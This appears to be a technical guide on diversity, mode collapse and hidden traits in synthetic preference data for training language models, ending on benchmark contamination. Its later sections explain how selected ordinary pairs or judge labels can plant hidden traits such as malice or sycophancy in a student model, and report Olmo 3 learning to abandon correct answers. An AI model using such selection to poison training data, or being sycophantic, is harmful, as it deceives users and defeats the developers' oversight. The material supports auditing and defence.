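- The prompts may cover only a few topics, or ask for the same things in different words.
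- The responses may be alike even when the prompts are varied, because a generator tends to reuse its favourite structures, openings and examples.
- The trained model's outputs may be alike even when the data is varied, because training itself can cause mode collapse.

For responses and outputs, the choice of texts to compare also matters. Sampling one prompt many times shows whether a model gives nearly the same answer each time, but not whether it opens its answers to unrelated prompts with the same phrase.

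### Six measures and what they miss

| Measure | Calculation | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate rate | Share of texts whose n-gram overlap with another text exceeds a threshold | Paraphrases, and any similarity below the threshold |
| Distinct n-grams | Number of different n-grams divided by the total number | Old ideas in new words |
| Self-BLEU | Average n-gram overlap of each text with all the others, using the translation score BLEU; higher means less diverse | Old ideas in new words |
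| Average embedding distance | One minus the average cosine similarity between the vectors that a language model assigns to the texts | How many groups the texts form |
| Vendi score | Effective number of different texts, from a matrix of their similarities | Whatever the chosen similarity measure misses |
| Topic coverage | Share of a list of topics that have enough prompts | Topics missing from the list, and repetition within a topic |

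The share of distinct n-grams falls as a sample grows because common words recur. An adjusted version of this measure therefore divides the number of distinct n-grams by the number expected from random draws. For *C* draws from a vocabulary of *V* equally likely n-grams, the expected number is V[1 − (1 − 1/V)^C].

To calculate the Vendi score of *n* texts, put their similarities in an n × n matrix *K* with ones on the diagonal, and let λ₁, …, λₙ be the eigenvalues of K/n, which sum to one. Then

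$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Bigr)$$

The score is 1 if all the texts are identical and *n* if they have nothing in common.

Suppose two models each write four metaphors about time. Model A writes "Time is a river", "Hours flow like water", "Days drift slowly downstream" and "Years run towards oceans". Model B writes "Time is a river", "Time is a thief", "Time is a candle" and "Time is a judge". To keep the arithmetic simple, let the similarity between two metaphors be 1 if they use the same image and 0 otherwise.

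| | Different words | Total words | Distinct words | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 16 | 16 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Model B | 7 | 16 | 0.44 | 4 |

Model A's metaphors express one idea and Model B's express four, but A scores far higher on the share of distinct words. A deduplication filter based on word overlap would also wrongly favor A. Any two of B's metaphors share three of the five different words they contain, an overlap of 0.6, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would delete three of B's metaphors and none of A's.

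Average distance and the Vendi score can also rank sets of texts differently. A set of four texts made up of two pairs of identical texts, with nothing in common between the pairs, has an average distance of 0.67 and a Vendi score of 2. A set of four texts that all have a similarity of 0.4 to one another has a lower average distance, 0.60, but a higher Vendi score, 3.3.

### How alike are responses from one model and from many?

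Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 responses to each request from each model. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity between one model's responses to a request was above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. These figures suggest that adding generators to a pool brings much less variety than a team might expect.

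These similarity scores are hard to interpret, though. Responses to unrelated prompts score only 0.1 to 0.2, but that baseline is too low because two responses to the same prompt share a topic and format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured a better baseline on responses from 43 of the original models. Pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 or 0.72, depending on the method used to separate the ideas, and 20 to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models do repeat themselves, but embedding similarity overstates how much.

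A human baseline would help more. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one from paid online workers and gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

They also counted ideas directly, by having a model label what each metaphor compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 responses from 15 newer models, and in 90.2% of 2,150 responses from the original study's models. The share of responses that use the most common idea is easier to interpret than a cosine, and a team can calculate it for a few hundred prompts at little cost.

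The effect is clearest in choices that should be random. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when every option should be equally likely, models pick the same one in more than 94% of calls. For some choices, the log-probabilities of the options differ by more than 14, or odds of over a million to one. Doubling the sampling temperature would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one.

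### Diminishing returns from one generator

In *Alignment, Simplified* (first released as *Is Free Self-Alignment Possible?*), Adila, Shin and colleagues (2024) had models without instruction training write a helpful and a harmful response to each query. As the number of samples grew, the average embedding distance between them fell. The helpful responses also received lower rewards, and the gap between helpful and harmful ones shrank. They concluded that producing such data at scale for DPO is probably counterproductive.

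That conclusion is too broad for today's datasets, which use much better generators. The falling distance is also odd, because the average distance between independent draws from one distribution stays about the same however many there are. Something else must have changed as the set grew, perhaps the mix of queries.

As more samples are drawn independently, each one adds fewer new items on average. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o 10,000 times for a random person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The answers contained about 255 names, 74 cities and 38 occupations.

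Asking for many answers in one call avoids some of this repetition, but with diminishing returns. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that, on questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 48% of those answers when it could give up to 10, 93% with up to 100 and 94% with up to 1,000. Part of that levelling off is inevitable, since coverage can't exceed 100%.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its diversity

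*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measures diversity after each of Olmo 3's public training stages. It uses 16 outputs per prompt from 7B models on 15 tasks and compares the answers after removing any visible reasoning. The table gives the average embedding distance as a share of the base model's.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
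|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Base model with reinforcement learning only | – | – | 93% |

DPO on the 200,000 strong-and-weak pairs lowered Think's diversity by only 4 points, but SFT had already removed most of the diversity Think could lose, so the small drop doesn't show that those pairs are harmless. Instruct had more diversity left after SFT, and DPO on its 260,000 pairs lowered it by 23 points.

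Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference at the SFT stage to the sources of the responses. Two related reasoning models generated Think's SFT data, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. That's plausible, but Instruct's SFT also started from the Think model and used direct answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of sources. SFT doesn't always reduce a model's diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that it can raise or lower diversity toward that of the target data.

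The lexical measures did not detect the collapse. On creative writing prompts, Think's adjusted distinct n-grams rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Its stories became more alike even though they used a more varied vocabulary, much like Model A with its rivers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends watching for a simultaneous fall in response entropy, unique n-grams and the spread of rewards during training. A team that waited for all three to fall could have missed this collapse.

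### What synthetic pairs did under domain shift

In January 2026, the same three researchers, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, published *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, a study of what happens when a team has human preferences for one kind of text but needs a model for another. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and a 7B Olmo 3 model with SFT and five preference methods. In the main test, the human preferences covered summaries of Reddit posts, while the target was news articles.

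One remedy was to make synthetic preference pairs for the target. Llama 3.3 70B wrote up to three summaries of each article, and each was labeled as preferred over the original human-written summary. A judge model, GPT-5-nano, picked the synthetic summary in 96.5% of 200 sampled pairs. The table shows how often the same judge picked the trained Llama model's summary over the human reference.

| Training data | SFT, Reddit | SFT, news | SFT and DPO, Reddit | SFT and DPO, news |
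|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Reddit data | 59.6% | 36.1% | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| Synthetic Reddit data | 72.4% | 44.2% | 90.5% | 62.9% |
| Synthetic news data | 95.7% | 83.4% | 95.8% | 78.5% |

The synthetic news data raised the win rate on news by 20 points with DPO and 47 with SFT alone. The same generator's summaries of Reddit posts helped much less, so most of the benefit came from training on news text.

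Preference training also reduced diversity. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 articles. The average embedding distance was 0.46 after SFT on the Reddit data and 0.24 after DPO on it. With synthetic news data, it was 0.07 to 0.08 for DPO and the other methods that learn from a fixed dataset. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the synthetic pairs kept the distance at 0.22 to 0.25.

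Sixteen summaries of one article ought to be similar, so the low figure isn't alarming on its own. The similarity across articles is more worrying. Summaries of pieces about food fads, a Greek island and football all began with "The article discusses" and continued with what the author argues or recommends. This template appeared in about 10% of the model's summaries and 10.5% of the 70B model's, compared with 0.2% of both human summaries and those from the Reddit-trained model. The judge evaluated one summary at a time, so it couldn't detect the repetition.

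The study doesn't show that synthetic labels always have this effect. One model wrote every chosen response and people wrote every rejected one, so the student could learn to treat the template as a sign of the chosen response. Both SFT and DPO used the synthetic data, so the effect can't be attributed to the preference pairs alone.

Counting the most common openings in the chosen responses would have exposed the template before training. The data also appeared redundant, since training on only a tenth of it changed the win rate on news little, from 78.5% to 77.1% with DPO and from 83.4% to 83.7% with SFT.

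### Why preference training sharpens a distribution

Even varied data with accurate labels can narrow a model. The best solution to the penalised training problem multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), where *r* is its score. If judges prefer response *a* to response *b* a share *p* of the time, the Bradley-Terry model makes e^(r_a − r_b) equal to p/(1 − p), which gives

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

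Suppose the student starts out equally likely to write either response, and judges prefer *a* 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the last factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the ideal student writes *a* 98% of the time. Matching the judges' 60% would require β = 1, which would keep the student much closer to its starting point.

Most synthetic datasets make this worse by recording only one verdict per pair, so a 60% preference looks like certainty. The loss on that pair then keeps falling however far apart the two probabilities move. The student stops separating them only when training ends or other pairs counteract the change, and adding more prompts doesn't change the exponent.

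In practice, equally good responses get different scores. Training turns these small, arbitrary differences into large differences in probability, whereas equal scores would leave the responses' relative probabilities unchanged. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and compared the averages with scores from reward models and judges. Agreement was weaker among responses that people rated about equally.

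The errors may also favour familiar text. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, a 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues on a prompting method called verbalized sampling found that annotators prefer responses a base model considers likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. If a response's score is its quality *q* plus α times its starting log-probability, the solution becomes

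$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{q(y)/\beta}$$

If three equally good answers start with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10%, and α equals β, the probabilities become 78, 20 and 2%, and the effective number of answers falls from 2.5 to 1.8. The evidence concerns human annotators, but a judge model that favours likely text would have the same effect.

### Removing duplicates and finding varied prompts

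Deduplication is the cheapest remedy. A set of 200,000 prompts contains about 20 billion pairs, so teams usually avoid comparing them all. A method called MinHash applies a random hash function to every n-gram in a prompt and keeps the smallest value. The chance that two prompts have the same smallest value equals their overlap *s*, the number of n-grams they share divided by the number of different n-grams in both. With 100 hash functions in 20 groups of five, the method compares two prompts only if all five values match in at least one group. The probability of that is

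$$1-(1-s^5)^{20}$$

The chance that two prompts receive a full comparison is 99.96% for an overlap of 0.8, 47% for 0.5 and 5% for 0.3. Nearly all close copies are therefore compared in full, while most unrelated prompts are not.

The main drawback of deduplication is that it can delete prompts that look alike but ask for different things, such as two mathematics problems with the same wording and different numbers. Reading 100 pairs just above the similarity threshold shows how often this happens. Deduplication also can't add missing topics, and it leaves paraphrases in place unless the team also compares embeddings. Adila and colleagues applied a similar filter within preference pairs, dropping those whose two responses were too close in the model's embedding space.

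Real user prompts add topics that a team might not think of. Jiang and colleagues took 37,426 requests from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and identified 26,070 as open-ended. Their own list had 17 categories of request, and GPT-4o found 314 more. But real prompts need filtering, and each filter narrows the set again. For example, Jiang and colleagues kept only English requests of 15 to 200 characters.

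Persona-based prompts are a synthetic alternative. A generator receives a description of a person and writes a request that this person might make. Some of Olmo 3's mathematics and coding prompts were made this way. The variety of the prompts depends on the personas. GPT-4o produced only 38 different occupations in 10,000 attempts, which suggests that a team should draw personas from varied documents or an outside list rather than let one model invent them freely.

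### Getting more variety from generators

Using more generators can vary the responses and weaken the link between which model wrote a response and its label. Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing SFT data from several models that were trained differently. Similarity between models limits the benefit, so a team should measure what each new generator adds before paying for it.

Changing the instructions takes fewer resources. In verbalized sampling, the prompt asks for several responses, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, and the team samples from the list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* found that this did about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for all the answers.

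Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of their request for a metaphor. The most effective one addressed the model as a poet known for startling imagery. It raised the diversity of one model's responses by 66% on one embedding measure, and the share of classifiable responses that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. They did not establish whether the metaphors were as good as those from the original request.

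### Choosing rare but good responses

Lanchantin and colleagues change which responses go into a pair and leave the DPO loss alone. Their method, DivPO, has four steps:

1. Sample many responses to a prompt from the student and score them with a reward model.
2. Put responses near the top of the score range in one group and those near the bottom in another. With scores from 0 to 10 and a threshold of 20%, the groups are 8 and above, and 2 and below.
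3. Choose the most unusual response in the top group, for example the one to which the student assigns the lowest probability.
4. Reject the most typical response in the bottom group.

At a threshold of zero, this is the ordinary best-against-worst pairing. A higher threshold gives up some quality for variety.

In the random-person task, 23% of the first names were distinct after ordinary DPO and 50% after DivPO, with similar quality scores. Lanchantin and colleagues also report a fall from 30% to 23% between the original Llama 3.1 8B and ordinary DPO, but this comparison is misleading because only 46% of the original model's outputs had the required format, so the 30% comes from a much smaller sample. The original model produced about 1,400 distinct names and the DPO model about 2,300.

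In another task, the model listed five keywords for a story. At a threshold of 30%, DivPO produced 75% more different words than DPO, with a quality score 6% lower. The original Llama model then turned the keywords into full stories, 16 for each title:

| Source of the keywords | Different words in 16 stories | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 766 | 0.161 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.164 |
| DivPO, threshold 10% | 737 | 0.163 |
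| DivPO, threshold 30% | 814 | 0.160 |
| DivPO, threshold 50% | 921 | 0.153 |

The advantage at 30% shrank to 15% in the full stories, and the trained models never wrote a whole story themselves. Counting different words is also the kind of measure that failed to detect the collapse in Olmo 3. DivPO is promising for short creative outputs, but these results don't show that it preserves ideas in long ones.

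The method also takes a lot of compute. The keyword experiment sampled 100 responses per prompt, so doing the same for 200,000 prompts would require 20 million responses and as many reward model calls. It therefore makes sense to use the method only for prompts where variety matters.

### Varying the contrast

A dataset can also be narrow in how its chosen and rejected responses differ. In *PopAlign*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built six kinds of response pair for every prompt, mostly with the chat model Yi-34B. They did not use a judge to label the pairs, but GPT-4 then checked a sample of 200 of each kind.

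| Chosen response | Rejected response | GPT-4 agrees with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Model thinks about how to answer well, then answers | Model thinks about how to answer badly, then answers | 91.5% |
| Yi-34B | Yi-6B | 88.0% |
| Yi-34B | Vicuna-33B, a lower-ranked model | 84.0% |
| Prompt contains good sample answers | Prompt contains bad sample answers | 76.5% |
| Answer begins with a prefix such as "(helpful, harmless)" | Answer begins with the opposite prefix | 75.5% |
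| Second draft | First draft | 55.5% |

Training Yi-6B on all six kinds of pairs raised its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general chat, from 11.8 to 19.0. Training on pairs that used only prefixes raised it to 16.9, and training on UltraFeedback's original pairs raised it to 15.8. On Arena Hard, a harder test, the original pairs did slightly better than all six kinds together (5.7 versus 5.5). Part of the gain on AlpacaEval may come from having more data, with six pairs per prompt instead of one.

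This variety comes with less accurate labels. GPT-4 disagreed with nearly half of the labels on second drafts, which were often too long and detailed. A team borrowing the idea could drop the second-draft comparisons or have a judge check their labels. The benchmark scores also don't show whether the trained model's outputs became more varied.

### When less diversity is acceptable

Some of the lost diversity consists of wrong answers, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurements on correct outputs only. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for less than 10% of the lost diversity on HumanEval, a coding test, 38% on a second coding test, 57 to 64% in mathematics and 83% on IFEval, the test of instruction-following.

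Diversity in a model's solutions to a mathematics problem matters when a team samples many of them and takes a vote, but not when a user wants only one answer. On GSM8K's school problems, voting over 16 samples improved the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Olmo 3 Think's by only 0.4, but Think was already right 93% of the time on a single attempt, so it had little room to improve. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) makes a similar point about proofs, where repeated sampling helps only if the samples take different approaches. Voting can also lower accuracy when the most common answer is wrong, as it did for every model on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

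Diversity matters more in creative writing and on contested questions. Stories from Think and Instruct beat the base model's in over 97% of comparisons but were 63% less diverse. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and controversial topics, Think's answers were 78% less diverse. Embedding distance can't show which viewpoints disappeared, so a team has to classify the positions in the answers, as Bhatia and colleagues did for immigration and abortion.

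Uniform responses are most clearly desirable when a request is dangerous, since a model that refuses such requests only nine times in ten is not safe. In the domain-shift study, synthetic safety data raised Llama's share of safe responses to prompts about violence from 33% to over 95% with every method except one form of reinforcement learning. But that score doesn't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests. The refusals can all be alike, but the prompts still need to vary and include harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

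## Traits that pass through the data without being visible in any pair

Some datasets change a student model's behaviour in ways that nobody could predict from reading the pairs. The best-known example is subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait of the model that generated its training data, even though the data is unrelated to that trait.

Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, and the lecture notes *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026) describe their experiment. A teacher model was told "you really love owls" and then wrote lists of random-looking numbers. A second model was then trained on those lists with SFT and became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal, although the lists contained only numbers.

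### Why the original effect needs a shared base model

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student starts from the same base model as its teacher, one sufficiently small training step on any text the teacher writes, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) explain this result in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*.

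A simplified version shows why. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the base model's by a small change δ. Its outputs then differ by about Jδ, where the matrix *J* describes how the outputs respond to the weights. A student at the base model that minimises squared error takes a step of ηJᵀJδ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

$$\delta^\top(\eta J^\top J\delta) = \eta\,\|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

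*J* depends on the prompts, but the overlap is never negative. If the student has a different base model, the gap between its outputs and the teacher's is no longer *J*δ, and the argument fails. Even with a shared base model, the theorem gives only the direction of the step, so it doesn't guarantee that the student will express the trait.

Experiments mostly agree with this limit. According to the slides *Subliminal Effects* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found that data from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed traits to a GPT-4.1 nano student but not to a Qwen2.5 one. However, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found weak transfer between base models in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*.

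Filtering out text that mentions the trait offers little protection when the teacher and student share a base model. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the student trained on faithful paraphrases written by a teacher with a favourite animal. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the preference and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it. For eagles, the increases were 11.1 and 12.8 points.

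A trait can enter preference data through the choice of pairs or labels, even if no generator has the trait. Many preference datasets use generators from a different model family than the student's, but this does not rule out that risk.

### Selecting ordinary pairs that add up to a trait

In February 2026, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in the paper *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, showed that part of an ordinary preference dataset can teach a trait that no single pair displays. Their method, logit-linear selection, leaves every response and label unchanged. It gives each pair a score:

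$$w = \bigl[\log \pi(y_c \mid x,t) - \log \pi(y_r \mid x,t)\bigr] - \bigl[\log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi(y_r \mid x)\bigr]$$

Here *t* is an instruction that describes the trait, such as "You really love owls", and π is the probability under a scoring model. The first bracket measures how strongly the model favours the chosen response with the instruction, and the second measures the same thing without it. A positive *w* means that the instruction shifts the model towards the chosen response. After adjusting the scores for length, the method keeps the highest-scoring pairs and trains a student model on them with DPO, without the instruction.

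In the experiments from *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, described by co-author Shetty (2026), OLMo 2 7B scored the pairs in Tülu 2.5, a general preference dataset. The team removed examples directly related to the target trait, then kept the top-scoring tenth. Student models trained on these subsets mentioned a target animal in unrelated answers, replied in another language although the data was all in English, or answered like a despotic ruler. One student, asked about personal budgeting, warned of "the elephant in the bushes". The effects also appeared in students from other model families.

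Aden-Ali and colleagues explain this by approximating the log-probability of a response as the inner product of two vectors of about 10,000 dimensions, one for the instruction and one for the prompt and response. Each instruction corresponds to a direction, and *w* measures how far the difference between the two responses points in that direction. Most pairs have nothing to do with owls, but few of their differences are exactly at right angles to the owl direction. If different model families represent text in similar ways, training on pairs selected with one model will push another in the same direction.

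Suppose that *w* follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01 in a dataset of 200,000 pairs. In a typical pair, the owl instruction changes the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by about 1%, which no reader could notice.

| Training set | Average *w* | Sum of *w* |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 random pairs | about 0 | about 0, give or take 1.4 |
| 20,000 highest-scoring pairs | 0.0176 | 351 |

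Each selected pair is still almost neutral, but together their scores add up to about 250 times the typical random deviation. Their effects in unrelated directions mostly cancel. Real training doesn't simply add up scores, but the example shows how pairs that all look harmless can together have a strong effect.

### When only the labels carry the trait

In on-policy data, the student writes both responses in a pair, so authorship doesn't reveal which one was chosen, but the judge can still pass on a trait. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral student, Qwen 2.5 7B, write five number lists for each prompt. A second copy of the same model, instructed to love a particular animal, acted as judge. It computed each list's log-probability with that instruction and with a neutral one. The list whose log-probability increased most under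 the animal instruction became the chosen response, and the one with the smallest increase became the rejected response.

They trained one student on up to 30,000 of these pairs and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped. They also trained a control student on a neutral judge's choices. The table shows how many points each student's preference for the target animal moved on multiple-choice questions with five animals.

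| | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, judge's labels, compared with control | +5.47 | +9.51 | +0.29 |
| DPO, swapped labels, compared with control | −7.87 | −3.73 | −1.07 |
| Gap between the two after DPO | 13.34 | 13.24 | 1.36 |
| Gap after SFT on the preferred or dispreferred lists | 1.22 | 2.26 | 1.35 |

DPO transmitted the preference for cats and lions far better than SFT did, but the effect for pandas was tiny. The judge picked the best and worst of five lists, which allows 20 outcomes, or about 4.3 bits. Magistrali and colleagues therefore understate the judge's contribution when they describe the label as a channel of one bit per pair.

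The experiment also made the signal unusually easy to pass on, because it subtracted the neutral judge's log-probabilities. A real judge normally reads two responses and names the better one. When Magistrali and colleagues tested a judge that worked more like this, choosing between two lists by letter, the effect was weak and often reversed. The student with normal labels preferred the target animal more than the swapped student did on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. Successful transfer should give well over 50%. A judge trained to have the preference gave better results for lions and pandas, but not for cats.

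Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, also used a judge's log-probability as the score, but without subtracting a neutral judge's. Their student models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, wrote invented words or numbers, eight attempts at a time, and training favoured the attempts that scored above the rest of their group. Of 48 combinations of student, judge, type of text and animals, 17 showed clear transfer.

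The shifts were small, though. A shift of 0.035 on their measure changes the relative likelihood of two animal names by only about 7%, and in several of the 17 cases the student's actual choice of animal hardly changed. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family than the student, so using such a judge is a sensible precaution against this route, but it wouldn't protect against logit-linear selection.

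### How training settings change the effect

Feng and colleagues found that the same data can have almost no effect or a very strong one, depending on how the student is trained. Many teams fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. The rank is the number of independent directions the correction can use. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 correction named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights could all change.

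Restricting the student (regularization) generally strengthens the hidden trait. Feng and colleagues suspect that restrictions favour simple changes, and that learning to love cats is a simpler change than memorising thousands of lists. More unique data also strengthens the trait. With 500,000 lists, the student with no restriction on its weights acquired it strongly, but repeating 10,000 lists 40 times did not have the same effect at higher ranks.

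The effect of logit-linear selection also depends on β, the DPO setting that holds the student close to its reference model. On one public dataset, students barely acquired the trait at β = 0.02, and the trait grew stronger as β rose from 0.04 to 0.16. The common setting of 0.1 is within that range, so a team can't assume that holding the student close to its reference model will keep hidden traits out.

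These figures are close to a worst case, because Feng and colleagues report each student's results at the learning rate that produced the most transfer. They also worked mostly with simple preferences, and more complex traits may need a higher rank.

### What was deliberate and what happened by accident

Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately put a trait into the data. The main exception comes from Olmo 3 Instruct, which abandoned correct answers more often after DPO.

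| How the trait entered | Intended? | Effect across model families |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher with the trait writes number lists | Yes | Weak or absent |
| Someone selects pairs that favour the trait | Yes | Yes |
| Judge with the trait labels the student's number lists | Yes | Not tested |
| Judge with the trait scores the student during reinforcement learning | Yes | None detected |
| Strong and weak models write ordinary responses | No | Yes, from Qwen3 to Olmo 3 |

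Blank and colleagues looked for direct examples of the habit in Olmo 3's data and found none. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and in those pairs both responses carried out a reasonable request. Chosen responses endorsed the user's stance 5.9% of the time, compared with 6.4% for rejected responses, so the student wasn't simply learning that agreement is preferred.

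Blank and colleagues used a model's internal activations to rank pairs by how strongly they seemed to encourage the habit, but discarding up to 60,000 of the highest-ranked pairs didn't reduce it either. Training on the 25,000 pairs that logit-linear selection rated most sycophantic produced a rate less than 3 percentage points higher than training on 25,000 random pairs. In the earlier illustration, no small group of pairs would be responsible, because a bias of 0.001 in every pair would add up to 200 over 200,000 pairs, while random variation would contribute only about 4.5 in either direction.

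The generators' own rates of giving up correct answers were a better predictor. Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on pairs from different generators, and the logarithm of the ratio between the chosen and rejected generators' rates accounted for 76% of the variation between students. This is strong evidence that an ordinary pipeline can spread an unwanted habit by accident, but it covers only one habit and students of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It doesn't show that animal preferences or malicious goals commonly spread this way.

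### Auditing a dataset for hidden traits

Reading samples can't show whether a dataset carries a hidden trait, because the evidence appears only when many pairs are combined. Giving the samples to a judge model has the same weakness. An audit has to measure the dataset's combined effect on a model.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, developed a method called SALVE that tries to describe this effect in words:

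1. Freeze the model and train a "soft prompt", a set of 128 or 256 vectors in place of the system prompt, to lower the training loss on the dataset.
2. Ask the same model to write out its system prompt in words.
3. Build up several candidate versions sentence by sentence, keeping those that give the lowest loss on a sample of the data.

SALVE recovered 20 prompts from number lists generated by teacher models with a preference for a particular animal, and 18 of the prompts named the right animal. An older method that also puts a soft prompt into words got 17 right. Seven other prompt-search methods, including one in which GPT-5.4-mini proposed the candidates, never named the right animal.

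In their test on preference data, Hu and colleagues used logit-linear selection to pick 25,000 of 740,000 Tülu 2.5 pairs that encouraged sycophancy, and another 25,000 that encouraged malice. They ran SALVE three times on each set with each of five models, four of which were unrelated to the model used to select the pairs. An auditing model then read each prompt that SALVE recovered and guessed how the training would change behaviour. For almost every model, at least one run produced a prompt that usually led to the right guess, while prompts recovered from random pairs almost never did.

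That is a promising result, but every pair in those sets had been picked for its effect. Hu and colleagues also recovered traits from number lists mixed with unrelated data, but they haven't shown that SALVE can find an accidental habit such as Olmo 3's. One prompt may capture only the strongest effect in a dataset, and it may include invented details. For example, a recovered prompt for sycophancy included an unrelated warning about carbohydrates. A team should run SALVE several times, compare the results with those from random data from another source, and treat a clean result as weak evidence of safety.

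SALVE can also find traits that the student doesn't acquire. Two Llama models showed almost no change after training on the number lists, yet SALVE still recovered the animal. Adding 16 random tokens to the students' system prompt brought out the preference, so a trait that seems harmless under one training setup may appear under another.

Egan and colleagues look for hidden traits in the student's weights. Their method, STIFLE, fine-tunes one base model separately on several datasets from the same teacher. A trait should change the weights in much the same way each time, while the changes from skills should vary. Suppose the change along a trait's direction averages 1 with a variance of 0.01, and the change along a skill's direction averages 5 with a variance of 4. Dividing average by variance gives 100 for the trait and 1.25 for the skill. Exaggerating the change along the resulting direction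 makes the model mention the trait in unrelated answers, so the auditor doesn't need to know what to look for.

STIFLE recovered animal preferences in Egan and colleagues' tests, and removing the direction it found suppressed those preferences with little loss of skill. But the method always returns a direction, even if there is no hidden trait. A team could try it on the chat, mathematics and coding parts of a preference dataset, although the published method uses ordinary fine-tuning rather than DPO.

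If a team can name a trait in advance, testing the models is simpler. The most useful check before generating any pairs is to measure the trait in each generator and judge. If the chosen generator shows it far more often than the rejected one, the team can change the models or use a varied pool of them with a judge. A team using someone else's dataset should ask who selected the pairs and from what larger collection, because a deliberately selected subset can look normal.

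The team can then train one student on the original labels and another on swapped labels, and compare both with the student before training. If a trait moves in opposite directions in the two students, it probably comes from the labels. The trial needs enough data, since Blank and colleagues needed at least 75,000 pairs to reproduce the full increase in Olmo 3's habit. It should also use the intended training settings, with an extra low-rank run as a more sensitive check.

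An audit should include open-ended requests, such as asking for a short story, because direct questions alone could miss the trait. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the target animal in everyday answers.

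## Removing benchmark questions from the training data

Benchmark contamination is easier to find than a hidden trait because the copied questions appear in the text. They may not harm the student model, but it can score well on questions it has already seen without being any better at the task, so the team can't tell whether its dataset worked.

### How test questions get into the data

Most teams reuse prompts from public collections, many of which contain benchmark questions. Some dataset builders included a benchmark on purpose, and some chatbot users pasted test questions into conversations that later became datasets. In its *Tulu 3* report (2024), the Allen Institute for AI compared public datasets with the benchmarks it planned to use.

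| Dataset | Benchmark | Share of benchmark with a match | Share of dataset removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evol CodeAlpaca | HumanEval (coding) | 70.7% | 3.5% |
| WildChat, GPT-4 conversations | Do-Anything-Now (jailbreaks) | 54.0% | 5.4% |
| WildGuardMix | Do-Anything-Now (jailbreaks) | 39.7% | 1.1% |
| NuminaMath-TIR | MATH | 18.2% | 11.3% |

For WildChat and WildGuardMix, the last column combines all the safety tests. Only 3.5% of the examples in Evol CodeAlpaca matched HumanEval, but they covered 71% of the test. Three of the four datasets also supply prompts for Olmo 3's preference set.

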